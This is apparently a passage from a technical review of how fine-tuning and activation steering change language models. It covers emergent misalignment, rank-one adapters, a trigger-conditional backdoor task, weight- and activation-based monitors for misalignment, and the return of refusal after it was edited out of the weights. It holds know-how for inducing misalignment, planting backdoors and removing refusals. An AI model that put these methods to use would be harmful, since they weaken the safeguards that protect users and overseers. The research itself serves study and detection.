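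## What fine-tuning writes into the output projection

Researchers can check a fact with one prompt because it has a right answer, but a behaviour shows up across many prompts. They therefore usually study a behaviour by fine-tuning a model to show it and then examining what changed.

Much of this work is about emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful example makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they had trained to write insecure code also began praising dictators and recommending crimes.

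### One adapter in one layer

In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a model that produces this effect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, on harmless questions paired with harmful answers about extreme sports, medicine or finance. They trained only a single rank-one adapter on the output projection of layer 24. They asked the model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

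With a single adapter, the model gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time after training on the sports data, 16% after the medical data and 21.5% after the financial data. More than 99.5% of its answers were coherent. With 336 adapters of rank 32, covering every layer, the model gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time after training on the medical data. The single adapter needed a higher learning rate and a larger scaling factor.

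The researchers chose the output projection because it writes directly to the residual stream, so the adapter's vector $b$ acts as a steering vector whose strength varies by token. As with edits to facts, the adapter's success shows that changing one output projection is enough to produce the behaviour, but it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning stores the behaviour there.

### A direction taken from activations

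In a companion study, the same group looked for misalignment in the activations. As with persona vectors, they subtracted the average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned ones, which gave one direction per layer. Adding the direction at a single middle layer of the original chat model caused misalignment in up to 50% of its answers.

In a model with nine rank-one adapters trained on medical data, removing each layer's own direction as the model ran cut misaligned answers from 11.25% to 0%. In a different fine-tune, with 336 adapters trained on sports data, removing a single direction taken from the first model cut misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%.

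The single adapter hardly writes along this direction, although one would expect it to. The cosine between $b$ and the direction was 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random vectors of 5,120 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in magnitude. Yet when the researchers steered the original model with each vector separately, the cosine between the resulting changes in later layers reached up to 0.42.

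The cosine similarity between $b$ and the activation direction is only 0.04. One suggested explanation is that both vectors contain the direction that matters, mixed with a lot of noise. In a test of this, removing the activation direction from $b$ reduced misalignment by 30%, even though it removed only about 0.16% of the vector's squared length. Removing the same direction from the whole residual stream at layer 24 reduced misalignment by 76%, but this also removes whatever the original weights write along that direction, so the larger figure doesn't measure the adapter's contribution alone.

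The other explanation is that different vectors have similar effects on later layers. Suppose a neuron has the row (1, 1, 0) in the input projection and the column (0, 0, 3) in the output projection. Adding (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) to an empty stream activates the neuron equally, so the stream after the layer is (1, 0, 3) or (0, 1, 3). The cosine between the two streams has risen from 0 to 0.9. The two explanations are compatible, and the 30% result suggests that shared content is only part of the answer.

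### General and medical adapters

The researchers used the model with nine adapters to check whether it had also learned during fine-tuning when to give misaligned answers. They measured how strongly each adapter acted while the model gave aligned and misaligned answers on medical and other topics, then trained simple classifiers on these measurements to tell the kinds of answer apart.

The classifiers distinguished medical from non-medical misaligned answers almost entirely by two adapters. Six others helped distinguish misaligned from aligned answers outside medicine. The researchers concluded that the six produce misalignment in general and the two produce bad medical advice. Steering with subsets of the adapters supported this division. However, the classifiers were weak, with at most 69% accuracy before the researchers restricted them to the most significant tokens. The two groups of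 adapters probably differ more in how much they contribute to each behaviour than in which behaviours they affect.

### Do different datasets lead to the same change?

The transfer from medical to sports data suggests that different harmful datasets teach a model much the same thing. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* (Arturi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in the weights. Weight changes from different datasets had relatively high cosine similarity and overlapped in a small number of directions. Models made by blending the weights of separate fine-tunes still gave coherent, broadly misaligned answers.

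The agreement between activation directions weakens when the datasets differ in format. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that in a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Format alone accounted for part of this difference. When they rewrote the medical data as programming exercises with the same content, the resulting direction in a Qwen model had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the original medical direction.

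Removing a direction from a different dataset could increase misalignment. The Olmo model trained on medical data gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports domain-specific directions. The shared direction therefore seems specific to a family of similar advice datasets, and one can't assume it represents misalignment in general.

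### When an adapter acts as a constant vector

Fine-tuning can also generalise in surprising ways without making a model harmful. A model fine-tuned only on the distances from "City 12345" to other cities can sometimes identify the real city, although no training example names it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) investigated several such cases in Gemma 3 12B, using an adapter on a single output projection.

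Their adapters had rank 64, so each could write in up to 64 independent directions. They recorded the vector an adapter added at each of 20 tokens in a training example and 20 tokens in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1. The adapter therefore wrote along a single line, even on the unrelated text, though the strength and sign could vary.

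Steering vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed the adapters on every task except one involving a backdoor. For the city task, however, Wang and colleagues chose where the constant vector acted, adding it only at the tokens of the code name.

In the backdoor task, the model had to choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. One fixed vector, added at the last token of every prompt, produced the right choice on nearly all new examples of the same kind. This suggests that the adapter need not act only when the trigger is present. Later layers can make the vector's effect depend on the trigger, much as the neurons in the antonym example responded only when a word and the task vector were both present.

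In Gemma, Wang and colleagues found preliminary evidence that attention makes the vector's effect conditional on the prompt. The vector seems to change which parts of the prompt the last token attends to, and the effect disappeared when they restored the original query vectors in all layers.

The model behaved correctly on the backdoor task but couldn't report that it had a backdoor, and it was worse at this with either the adapter or the vector than before training. The task therefore shows that a constant vector can produce conditional behaviour, but not that the model reasoned about its training.

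Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as risk, and that fine-tuning finds a vector that activates them. For a model trained to be cautious, the vector promoted words for "lowering" and "cautious" in several languages. But in the tasks with code names, the obvious candidate for such a vector was the activations for the real concept minus those for its code name, and the learned vectors hardly resembled it. Different training runs also gave quite different vectors, so if these vectors do activate an existing concept, there must be many ways to do so.

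### Describing a learned behaviour

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, applied the same approach to behavioural self-awareness, a model's ability to describe its learned behaviours without having been trained to do so. They trained models to take financial risks, write insecure code, or trick a user into saying a particular word. Each score is the share of answers that showed this self-awareness.

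| Trained behaviour | Rank-32 adapters in all layers | One rank-one adapter on an output projection | Trained steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Writing insecure code | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Making the user say "ring" | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Making the user say "spring" | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

A single vector was enough for the simpler behaviours, but the word game benefited somewhat from a larger change. These results may provide little evidence of self-awareness. For example, the model had to say in one word whether it prefers risk or safety, and a vector that merely favours the word "risk" would score well on that question. The vectors for risk-taking and insecure code had cosine similarities near zero, and each worked poorly on questions about the other behaviour. This is more consistent with separate associations than with a general capacity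 for self-knowledge.

### Mathematics with fixed vectors

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained only one fixed vector per layer for mathematical problem solving, a skill that seems less likely to fit in a vector. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of showing the model worked solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

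| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.6 | 29.3 | 1.1 | 66.0 |
| Training all weights | 78.9 | 86.5 | 76.5 | 87.2 |
| Fixed vectors only | 73.8 | 79.9 | 70.4 | 87.2 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 74.2 | 85.4 |

The vectors provided most of the gain, but in three of the models they fell 5 to 7 points short of full training. LoRA reduced those gaps to between 1 and 2.5 points. Sinii and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's finer control over what it adds to the stream, since its additions can depend on the input.

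They conclude that the models already had the reasoning skills and that training amplified them. This is partly circular, because they start from the premise that a vector can only strengthen existing features. Some of the improvement may also come from learning the answer format. The model was rewarded only for answers it put in a box, and a model that scores 0.6% before training has probably not learned to do that.

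In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, training a single vector at one layer recovered a substantial part of the gain, and this worked for many choices of layer. But the effect of an early vector, once it reached a later layer, was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained at that layer. The vectors therefore don't seem to share a single direction for reasoning.

A stronger argument that the skill was already there comes from the size of the change. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, adapted Qwen2.5-7B with

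$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_i v_i P_i\right)V^\top$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from splitting the original weight matrix into its strongest directions, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices share. Training 13 such numbers with reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%.

Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. That is enough to record the details of about four people from the invented biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li used to measure capacity. But 208 bits can't hold a method for solving word problems, so almost everything the model needs to solve them must be in its original weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that training mainly changed the style of the answers, perhaps by making them longer.

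The result depends on the model and the training method. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked solutions, reached only 83% with 13 trained numbers. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Qwen's original training may have included similar problems. The argument from size is also much weaker for the misalignment adapter, because its vector $b$ alone has 5,120 numbers.

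### Why training finds the broad behaviour

A model trained only on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that this narrow solution exists but that training doesn't normally reach it. They describe the experiments in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) and, in more detail, in the post *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*.

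Training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice made Qwen2.5-14B give bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't produce bad medical advice without the general misalignment. That required adding a penalty whenever the model's predictions on other subjects moved away from those of the original model. The model then gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. This worked even when the researchers trained only a single steering vector, another case of a fixed vector producing a behaviour that depends on the topic.

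They then compared the two solutions on the medical training data. The general one fitted the data better and did so with a smaller change to the model, which they call efficiency. To measure stability, they replaced part of each solution $x$ with noise $y$ perpendicular to it:

$$x' = \sqrt{1 - \varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

The narrow solution got worse faster as $\varepsilon$ increased. When they dropped the penalty and kept training, the narrow models became broadly misaligned.

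Surprisingly, general misalignment fits the medical data better than a solution specific to medicine. In a discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow solution needs a filter for medical questions, and that the filter's misses add heavily to the training loss. Suppose the general model gives every training token a probability of 0.5. The narrow model gives 95% of the tokens a probability of 0.6, and the 5% where its filter fails a probability of 0.001. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.57, but training minimises the average of $-\log p$, which is 0.69 for the general model and 0.83 for the narrow one.

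A commenter objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions, so the filter should rarely fail. The researchers hadn't tested the explanation. Their measurements show why training favours the general solution once both solutions are available, but not why general misalignment is so easy to reach from the original model.

### How robust is the effect?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky and then safe financial advice, using either a single rank-one adapter or rank-32 adapters throughout the model. They reproduced emergent misalignment in both set-ups. At first, training on about 40 safe examples seemed to remove it, and further training on risky advice didn't bring it back.

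The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so that result isn't good evidence for a switch that training can easily turn on and off. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They also looked for a sudden turn in the adapter's direction, which Turner and colleagues had linked to the onset of misalignment. They saw one around step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour and didn't recur in later phases.

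Their results cast doubt on claims about how quickly the behaviour appears and disappears, and on the proposed warning sign in the weights. But their own models did become misaligned, so the results don't show that the behaviour itself is an illusion.

The training method also affects how misaligned a model becomes. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. With rank-32 LoRA, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they trained all the weights on the same data. Full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice did produce broad misalignment, so the difference doesn't hold for every dataset. Still, results from a small adapter don't always carry over to full fine-tuning.

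### A stored behaviour or a switch?

If fine-tuning only switches on something already present in the model, that thing should be detectable before fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for it by running the original Qwen2.5-14B on identical answers, preceded by an instruction that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. The differences in activations between the two cases gave a small set of directions for the speaker's character.

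Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing these directions from the residual stream throughout training. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This is the most direct evidence for a switch, but it is seriously weakened because the model trained without these directions also failed to learn the narrow task of giving bad advice. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to act as any kind of bad adviser, not just the link between narrow and broad misbehaviour. When the directions were removed only after training, misalignment fell by about a third, so the fine-tuned model may have had other ways of producing the same behaviour.

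In the corresponding experiment on the weights, by contrast, Nadaf prevented the matrices that write to the stream from changing along these directions, and the model still became misaligned, with 26.6% misaligned answers against 26.7% without the restriction. The output projection apparently doesn't need to write the character directions itself, because other parts of the model can turn a different vector into them. This fits the cosine of 0.04 in the rank-one model. An engineer who searched the weight change for the activation direction could therefore miss most of the change that produces the misalignment.

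Drake and Eberstadt provide some evidence that the misaligned behaviour goes back to the model's original training. When they took a misalignment direction from one model and added it to another that shared only that training, 2.8% of answers were misaligned, against about 1.1% for random directions. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), steering alone also produced the behaviour in Qwen3.5-27B, but it had almost no effect at layers 24 and 25. This suggests that the vector doesn't contain the whole behaviour, because its effect depends so much on which layers come after it.

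Some of those later components are attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on medical, financial and sports data, with adapters on both attention and MLP layers. In each copy, they replaced the outputs of five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9%, from 50.7% to 12.5% and from 41.7% to 11.1%. Three of the five heads were the same in all three copies. The test used only nine prompts, but replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect.

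However, fine-tuning must add some information about when to misbehave, not just switch the model to a general evil character. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to their training data in the original model's activations. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75 across four models trained on insecure code. When they instead told the original models to be evil, the correlation ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, with no consistent pattern. The two medical adapters also suggest that fine-tuning adds this information.

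For the small adapters, the evidence best suggests that the new weights store a switch and some conditions for using it, while the original weights supply most of the behaviour. The case is strongest for the 13 trained numbers, which have no room for anything else. It is weaker for full fine-tuning, which has room to store new behaviour as well as activate old behaviour. A switch can make a model reckless because the model has already learned from its training text how reckless people talk. This explanation does not extend to new facts, such as an invented person's birthday, because the original weights do not contain them.

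## Which kind of change carries over to new situations

If a weight change and an activation change were equivalent, they should work equally well on prompts unlike the ones used to create them. There is reason to expect a difference, because Adila and colleagues derived their equivalence only for small changes, and a fixed vector can't copy a change that varies with the input. Few studies have tested this directly. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that researchers mostly compare steering methods with one another or with prompting, and rarely with fine-tuning.

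### Steering by adding and subtracting fine-tunes

One of the few direct tests comes from Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. They have a model answer simple questions twice, once with an instruction to show a trait such as sycophancy and once with an instruction to show its opposite. They then remove the instructions and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers. If $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$ are the weights of the two copies, the method, contrastive weight steering, is

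$$w = \theta_+ - \theta_-, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + k\,w$$

The number $k$ sets the strength, and a negative $k$ steers the model away from the trait. The starting weights $\theta$ can belong to the original model or to another fine-tune of it.

Subtracting one fine-tune's weight changes from the other's removes the changes they share. Suppose training on flattering answers changes two weights by (3, 5), and training on blunt answers changes them by (−3, 5), because both sets of answers are short and the second weight affects length. The difference is (6, 0), which changes flattery but not length. Persona vectors apply the same idea to activations, and Fierro and Roger used them as their main activation-based baseline.

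The test prompts for sycophancy differed more from the training questions than those in earlier evaluations of activation steering. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on these prompts. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone. The results were similar for a model trained on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user always suggested the right answer. In the test problems the user was always wrong, and weight steering was better at stopping the model from going along with the suggestion.

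They also steered models towards "evil" and gave them multiple-choice questions with an ethical and an unethical option. When the models answered directly, weight steering carried over to these questions better than activation steering. When the models reasoned first, the results depended heavily on the exact format, and activation steering more often led to a final answer that didn't match the reasoning.

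The last comparison was about refusals. A model trained on school maths problems had learned never to refuse them, and Fierro and Roger wanted it to refuse harmful requests written in the same style. They had only blatantly harmful requests to work with. Weight steering restored the refusals, while activation steering based on the same data didn't. Mixing those requests and refusals into the maths training also generalised surprisingly far.

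These results are evidence that the two kinds of steering aren't interchangeable, but they don't show why. The weight change was learned by gradient descent and its effect can vary with the input, whereas a persona vector is a fixed, untrained average. Xu and colleagues found that a fixed vector came close to the weight changes once it was trained, so training may explain some of the gap. Fierro and Roger acknowledge that they mainly studied one activation method, used simple tasks, and checked side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. They also made little effort to tune weight steering, so they regard their results as a lower limit on what it can do.

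### A separate comparison

In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Another language model scored how strongly the answers showed a trait, from 0 to 100. For each method, they chose the setting with the highest trait score among those that kept the answers coherent. They used GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems, to measure damage to other abilities. The original Llama model scored 77.1 on it, and the original Qwen model scored 78.5.

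| | Trait, original model | Trait, activation steering | Trait, weight steering | GSM8K, activation steering | GSM8K, weight steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0.0 | 14.1 | 90.7 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| Llama, hallucination | 17.0 | 61.5 | 99.1 | 73.1 | 36.1 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 3.6 | 63.9 | 87.1 | 75.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen, evil | 0.0 | 8.6 | 65.6 | 78.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 11.5 | 89.0 | 100.0 | 71.6 | 63.8 |
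| Qwen, sycophancy | 4.4 | 90.5 | 91.0 | 75.7 | 63.8 |

Weight steering produced more of the trait in every case, though for sycophancy in Qwen the difference was tiny. It sometimes did much more damage. When Perin and colleagues reversed the weight change to suppress hallucination in Llama, the model's GSM8K score fell to 0.3. They had chosen the strength to produce the trait, not suppress it, so a milder setting might have avoided this.

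In three of the six cases, adding the change from a single fine-tune towards the trait gave a higher score than the contrastive method, which uses a second fine-tune.

This comparison supports the claim that weight steering is stronger, but not the claim that it generalises further, because the test questions were the same kind as those used to construct the changes.

### Detecting a trait from the weights

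A weight direction $w$ for a trait can also be used to detect that trait. A high cosine between $w$ and the weight change from fine-tuning suggests that the fine-tuning moved the model towards the trait. Fierro and Roger tried this with a direction for "evil" and fine-tunes on datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Except in a few odd cases, the cosine separated these fine-tunes from harmless ones, and this didn't require finding a prompt on which the model behaved badly.

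Activations can provide a similar warning. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked how far fine-tuning moved four models of 7 to 9 billion weights along seven directions related to alignment. Across 468 saved versions, their monitors missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and gave false alarms for 2.0% of the others. On a further dataset, harmless fine-tuning also moved the activations a long way. The pattern across the seven directions still distinguished it from dangerous fine-tuning, but a weight monitor that reports only one number provides no such pattern.

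The main advantage of the weight method is that it needs no test prompts, so it could detect a tendency that the prompts would fail to trigger. But Fierro and Roger point out that it may detect only the kinds of misalignment that people know how to demonstrate in training data. It would also miss misalignment that comes from a model's reasoning at run time instead of from a trait that training strengthened.

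### When activation steering can be trusted

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many inputs. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual vector, a difference of averages, often shifts behaviour the wrong way. The researchers calculated how sharply the loss for the desired behaviour curves in each direction the steering vector can change. Steering along the sharpest directions reversed the intended behaviour in every condition they tested, shifting it the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs.

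Whether a trait can be steered depends a lot on the examples used to build the steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 datasets on personality and assistant behaviour with Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between matched examples pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated examples with the behaviour from those without it. Seven ways of wording the training prompts produced different directions for the same behaviour, but the resulting vectors worked about equally well.

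Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, turned separation into a single number:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the steering vector, and the denominator is the variance of the activations within the positive examples plus the variance within the negative ones. Suppose the positive activations are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative ones are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The vector is (2, 0), each group has a variance of 1, and the ratio is 4/2 = 2. If the second numbers are 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1, the vector is the same but the ratio falls to 4/18, or about 0.2.

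Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the vector shifted the model's answers. To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the steering vector recovered that direction. This suggests that when the examples are noisy, the vector probably fails because it points in the wrong direction.

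Their test split each dataset in half, so it predicts steerability on new examples from the same dataset, not on a new kind of prompt. All the questions were multiple-choice. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tested a larger shift by changing the language of the prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the intended effect mostly carried over, but the side effects grew. For 11 of the 13 methods, steering harmed instruction-following more in the new languages, and for nine it harmed fluency more. Activation methods also tended to keep less of their effect than a prompt asking for the same behaviour.

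Better activation methods could narrow the gap that Fierro and Roger found. The method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) still adds a single direction at one layer but chooses it differently. On AxBench, a test of steering towards particular concepts, it scored 75% to 151% higher than a difference of averages, but lower than prompting.

The effect of steering also depends on which component is steered. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering attention heads reduced sycophancy most effectively, while steering MLP outputs sometimes did worse than no steering.

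The evidence on sycophancy is mixed. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested ready-made vectors for critical roles that weren't built to reduce sycophancy. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), they achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction from a purpose-built vector, and the model remained accurate when the user was right. But the second paper's own search of two small models found no usable direction for controlling whether they give in to pushback. One weak result for activation steering is therefore limited evidence about the method in general.

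### From a steering vector to edited components

Translating a change from one space into the other is a more controlled test, because both versions start from the same information. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts a steering vector into weight edits without any training. It treats each attention head and MLP neuron as a separate component and changes those that already write along the vector or against it, rather than pushing every activation equally.

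For an MLP neuron with output column $w_j$ and a positive average activation, their rule comes down to

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \lambda_j\,\hat v, \qquad \lambda_j = \frac{\max(|\cos(v, w_j)| - \rho\alpha,\ 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\hat v$ is the steering vector scaled to length one. The number $\rho$ controls the total size of the edit, and $\alpha$ controls how many components it leaves alone.

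The small MLP from earlier had the columns (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 5). Let $v$ be (0, 1), $\rho = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Their cosines with $v$ are 0, 0.71 and 1, so the columns become (2, 0), (−1, 1.41) and (0, 6).

| Input | Original output | After the edit | Amount added along $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2.83) | 0.83 |
| (2, 1) | (3, 6) | (3, 7.41) | 1.41 |

A fixed vector would add the same amount to both. The edit adds more when the neurons that write along $v$ are more active.

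Sun and colleagues report that, at matched performance on other tasks, Steer2Edit beat the best steering method by 17.2% on refusing disguised harmful requests, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening a model's reasoning. The vector used for the reasoning edit came from GSM8K, but the edit also shortened reasoning on harder mathematics, science and programming questions, with comparable accuracy. Two of the three steering methods hardly shortened it. Those two act at a single layer, while the edits were spread across the network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing weights instead of activations.

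The edits that worked best for safety and truthfulness were mostly in a few attention heads, while those for reasoning length were spread over MLP neurons in many layers. Sun and colleagues conclude from this that different components encode different behaviours. But the rule selects components by their average output, which again doesn't show where the model stores anything.

Steer2Edit did less well in tests by Perin and colleagues. It produced more of the trait than activation steering in four of six cases, but in all six it lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, by 4 to 8 points. Activation steering lowered them by at most one point. They chose the strongest coherent setting for each method, which may have favoured harsher edits.

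Their own conversion adds a matrix $ba^\top$ to attention output projections. The column $b$ is the steering direction. The row $a^\top$ comes from the input directions to which the original projection responds most strongly, with signs that make $a \cdot \mu$ positive for the average input $\mu$. If $a$ is (3, −1) and the average input is (1, −1), the edit pushes by 4 along $b$ on that input. On the unusual input (0, 1), it pushes by −1, opposite to the steering direction.

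At one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, this edit produced more of the trait than activation steering did for the same drop in MMLU score. Perin and colleagues attribute the advantage to encoding the intervention in the weights. But a program could add the same amounts to the activations at run time, as with any adapter, so the advantage must come from what the edit adds, probably because the amount depends on the input.

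They also tried the edit on tests unlike the original questions, and 11 of 12 scores moved in the expected direction, but the shifts were small. Adding "evil" lowered accuracy on a test of moral judgement from 50.1% to 45.7%, while the same kind of edit had raised the trait score from 0 to 63 on the original questions. They didn't run activation steering on these tests, so the results don't show whether the edit or steering carries over better.

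### From a weight change to a steering vector

Kunda and colleagues translate in the other direction, starting with LoRA adapters. Let $s$ be the strength of an adapter, and $h'(x, s)$ the activation that the adapted model produces for input $x$. For small $s$,

$$h'(x, s) \approx h(x) + s\,\frac{\partial h'}{\partial s}(x, 0)$$

The derivative is the direction in which the activation starts to move as the adapter is turned on. It differs between inputs, so it is averaged over many of them to get one fixed vector. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* instead averages the full difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same prompts.

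The translation introduces two errors. The straight-line approximation leaves out curvature, and the bound on this error grows with $s^2$. Averaging then leaves out how the effect varies between inputs. Suppose an adapter of strength $s$ turns an activation of $x$ into $(1+s)^2 x$, for example by scaling two successive layers by $1+s$ each.

| At $s = 1$ | Added for $x = 1$ | Added for $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
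| The adapter itself | 3 | 9 |
| Straight-line approximation | 2 | 6 |
| One fixed vector | 4 | 4 |

Reducing $s$ makes the straight-line approximation more accurate, but the fixed vector still adds too much for one input and too little for the other. Kunda and colleagues therefore developed a method for combining adapters, designed to keep both errors small.

The experiment used adapters trained for three styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language) and tested every combination in three models. The table shows how often the output had each requested style.

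| | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing steering method on average | 1.1% | 45.8% | 44.1% | 30.3% |
| Vectors derived from adapters | 19.8% | 65.9% | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| Adapters combined in the weights | 74.8% | 94.4% | 70.6% | 79.9% |

Most of the improvement over existing steering came from one Qwen model. In Gemma, the new vectors were ahead by less than one percentage point.

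The weight changes were far more effective than the vectors derived from them, and the gap was largest for analogies, which have to fit the question. Converting a weight change into a vector seems to lose something, but some of the loss comes from leaving out the other layers, because Kunda and colleagues applied the vectors at one layer and the adapters at every layer. Their tests also measured whether a style appeared on ordinary questions, not whether it carried over to unfamiliar ones.

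### When a behaviour comes back

Some of the brevity edits that Glass and colleagues built into models' weights faded after further training, even though a change in the weights might seem more durable than one that a program applies at run time. They ran the same test on refusal. They cut refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 6% by removing or weakening the refusal direction in the weights of the same five models.

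They then fine-tuned all the weights on a general set of instructions and answers, of which only about 0.1% were refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61%, which undid 69% of the edit's effect on average. To check whether training had also undone the edit itself, they measured how strongly the matrices could write along the refusal direction $d$:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{tuned}} \rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}} \rVert}{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{original}} \rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}} \rVert}$$

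A value of 0 means the edit is intact, and 1 means the matrices have regained their full strength along $d$. The average was 0.01. Across all 20 runs, including those on brevity, recovery of the behaviour did not correlate significantly with recovery of the weights.

After reinforcement learning on a different dataset, the refusal rate was only 7%. This training used harmful prompts and gave low rewards for harmful answers, but included no written refusals to imitate. Since the data and settings also differed, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning in general disrupts such edits less.

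A behaviour can return without anyone reversing the edit that removed it. Suppose one layer writes (1, 2) when a request is harmful. The first number represents "harmful" and the second "refuse", and a later layer starts a refusal when the second number is above 1. The edit changes that layer's output to (1, 0), so the model complies. Fine-tuning could then teach the later layer to respond to the first number instead. The model would refuse again, although the edited layer still writes (1, 0).

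The recovery suggests that refusal normally passed through the refusal direction but wasn't stored entirely there, though this is only one possibility because Glass and colleagues didn't trace how the models recovered. The edited models probably kept much of what refusing requires, such as recognising a harmful request, and a small number of examples was enough to reconnect it. Training may also have built parts of the behaviour anew. Steering the recovered models along the old direction would show whether they still depend on it, but the study didn't include that test.

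The same result shows a limit of inspecting weights. Someone who checked only whether the edit was still there would have found it almost unchanged and wrongly concluded that the models had stopped refusing. Glass and colleagues therefore recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training.

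## Whether to take a model apart by its weights or by its activations

Glass and colleagues knew which direction to measure in the weights because they had edited it themselves. For most behaviours nobody knows where to look, so researchers first have to split the model into parts small enough to study. Most of them split the activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small extra network that learns to rewrite each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few vectors from a long list:

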